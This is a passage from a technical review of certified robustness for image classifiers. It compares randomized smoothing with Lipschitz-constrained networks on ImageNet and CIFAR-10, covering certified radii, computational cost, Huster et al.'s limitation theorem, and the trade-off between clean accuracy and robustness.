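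Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz constant. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier chooses a given class after noise of standard deviation σ, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. The class keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so

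certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report this trade-off on ImageNet for an existing classifier that first removes the noise with a diffusion model:

| Noise σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2 |
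|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

At radius 1, smoothing certifies 52.4% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. Smoothing studies often use 1,000 or fewer test images, but even with 500 the standard error would be about two points, so chance cannot explain the 30-point gap. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are much closer. With σ = 0.25, smoothing has 86.6% accuracy at radius 0 and certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424.

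Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the trade-off by letting a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image. That choice must also be stable, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, a version with a fine-tuned classifier certified 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. Using σ = 0.5 for every image did better at radius 1 but certified nothing at radius 2.

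Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it has to estimate p from a sample. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or 23 seconds with the second network. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. A prediction without a certificate still takes around 100 passes through the network. Once its norms are known, a Lipschitz network needs only one pass to produce both a prediction and a certificate.

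Researchers are trying to speed up certification. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its certified radii on separate data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by calculating the effect of noise on a local linear approximation of the network. An approximation can reintroduce false certificates unless the method accounts for the approximation error.

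Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because it takes a lot of computation and because its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. The usual limit on that chance is 0.1% per image, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. But lowering the limit need not reduce the certified radius much. If all 10,000 votes agree, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.2σ with a 0.1% limit and 3.0σ with a limit of one in a million. Doubling the number of votes restores the original radius. The need for thousands of passes per image is therefore the stronger objection. Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling error, but as Murray showed, they can still be false if they ignore rounding.

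| | Lipschitz network | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, if the code and arithmetic are sound | None | Small, adjustable chance of error |
| Passes per prediction | 1 | 1 | About 100 |
| Passes per certificate | 1, after computing the norms | – | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Needs special training | Yes | Yes | No, but training on noisy images helps |
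| Main weakness | Low accuracy on ImageNet | New attacks may succeed | Slow |

Standard smoothing is rarely practical for a system that must certify each input in real time. If certification can run offline, or only a few images need it, smoothing is the better choice on ImageNet. Adversarial training suits applications where measured robustness is enough.

### The objection from simple functions

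Some of the accuracy gap could arise because layer-by-layer limits exclude functions that a robust classifier needs. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) raised this objection in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, using the absolute value as their example. The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, but a plain ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2. They proved that, under the maximum norm, no plain ReLU network can compute |x| with a smaller product bound.

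Their proof tracks how much a function's slope varies along a line:

variability = total change in slope + size of the slope at the far left + size of the slope at the far right

For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, a total change of 2, and has size 1 at both ends. The variability is therefore 4. A straight line of slope 1 has a variability of only 2. A ReLU cannot increase this quantity, and a weighted sum of functions can increase it at most by the sum of the absolute weights. Under the maximum norm, the largest such sum for any output is exactly the layer's norm, so across the whole network

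variability ≤ 2 · product bound

A network that computes |x| must therefore have a product bound of at least 2, and this minimum rises with each added corner. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with ten corners its variability is 22, so the product bound must be at least 11. A radius computed from a bound of 11 would be eleven times too small.

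Huster and colleagues extended this result to the Euclidean norm with a one-sentence argument that is wrong. They assumed that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds the norm induced by the maximum norm, but for the matrix with a single column (1, 1), these norms are √2 and 1. Even if the assumption were true, the Euclidean constraint would allow a larger family of networks, so the limit would not carry over. The conclusion about |x| still holds, because Anil and colleagues showed that plain ReLU layers with limited Euclidean norms cannot represent it at full slope.

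Huster and colleagues were objecting to a method of computing Lipschitz bounds, and they thought that better methods could produce much more robust classifiers. They measured the Euclidean distance from each example to the nearest one of another class, and for 95% of CIFAR-10 examples it was at least 4.58. A function that takes its value from the nearest known example could therefore classify those examples correctly under any perturbation shorter than 2.29, which is about 16 times 36/255. They acknowledged that such a function would probably do badly on new images.

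In their experiments on MNIST, strengthening the penalty on the product bound enlarged the certified region at first, then only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about equally weak on training and test images, which suggested underfitting. They also tried bounding two layers together, which gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1 for |x| but still overestimates the constant for some other functions. They called for a family of networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

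Later designs largely provide this by dropping the plain ReLU layer that the theorem assumes. GroupSort layers and residual ReLU layers can both represent the absolute value at full slope, and both have approximation theorems for single-output functions. Huster and colleagues' theorem is still a good reason not to constrain a plain ReLU network, but LipNeXt uses the absolute value as its activation, so the theorem cannot explain why LipNeXt reaches only 57.0% on ImageNet.

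### Whether the lost accuracy is inherent

Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that the trade-off is inherent, but also cites work that claims to reconcile the two through better definitions or training. The argument for an inherent trade-off resembles the one about fragile features, which a robust network must give up even if they help predict the class.

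Training for larger radii tends to lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the almost-orthogonal AOL network had higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt (49.0% against 43.3%), but lower clean accuracy (71.6% against 85.0%).

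Chiron and colleagues' results suggest that the loss function causes part of this. Dividing the scores of a network with L = 128 by 128 makes it 1-Lipschitz without moving any decision boundary, so the limit of 1 doesn't rule out the boundaries that gave 88.6% clean accuracy. Training failed to find them because a small L keeps the scores close together, and the network can still lower its cross-entropy by widening the margins on images it already classifies correctly. Raising L from 1 to 4 improved clean accuracy by 15 points and CRA by 6. Above L = 4, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA at 36/255 started to fall.

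A tight limit also makes the network underconfident. With L = 1, its average confidence was 23 points below its accuracy. Rescaling the scores after training can correct this without changing any certified radius. Chiron and colleagues instead adjusted L during training until confidence matched accuracy, which happened at about L = 35 on CIFAR-10, but CRA is much lower at that value than at L = 4.

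More data can improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Adding generated images to the training data raised the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, so its earlier results had not reached any limit set by the task itself. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to CRA.

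Larger models help only if they have enough data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further and trained it on CIFAR-10 without generated images, clean accuracy kept improving but CRA fell, which they attribute to overfitting. With generated images, doubling the model from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, CRA at 36/255 by 2.5 points, and CRA at 108/255 by only 0.9 points. On the 400 ImageNet classes, every increase in width improved both clean accuracy and CRA.

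Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's data rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% clean accuracy slightly exceeds its ordinary counterpart, at 95.3%, though the comparison is imprecise because the counterpart has a different, smaller architecture.

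At small radii, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from the loss function, the amount of data and the size of the model. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are usually far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at a radius of 36/255, but nobody has shown that a network can learn one from a realistic amount of data. The evidence that these factors explain the loss of accuracy is weaker at larger radii, where larger models have helped less.

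Closing the gap with more data and larger training runs alone could take an enormous amount of computation. Brau and colleagues describe a scaling study of adversarial training by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.
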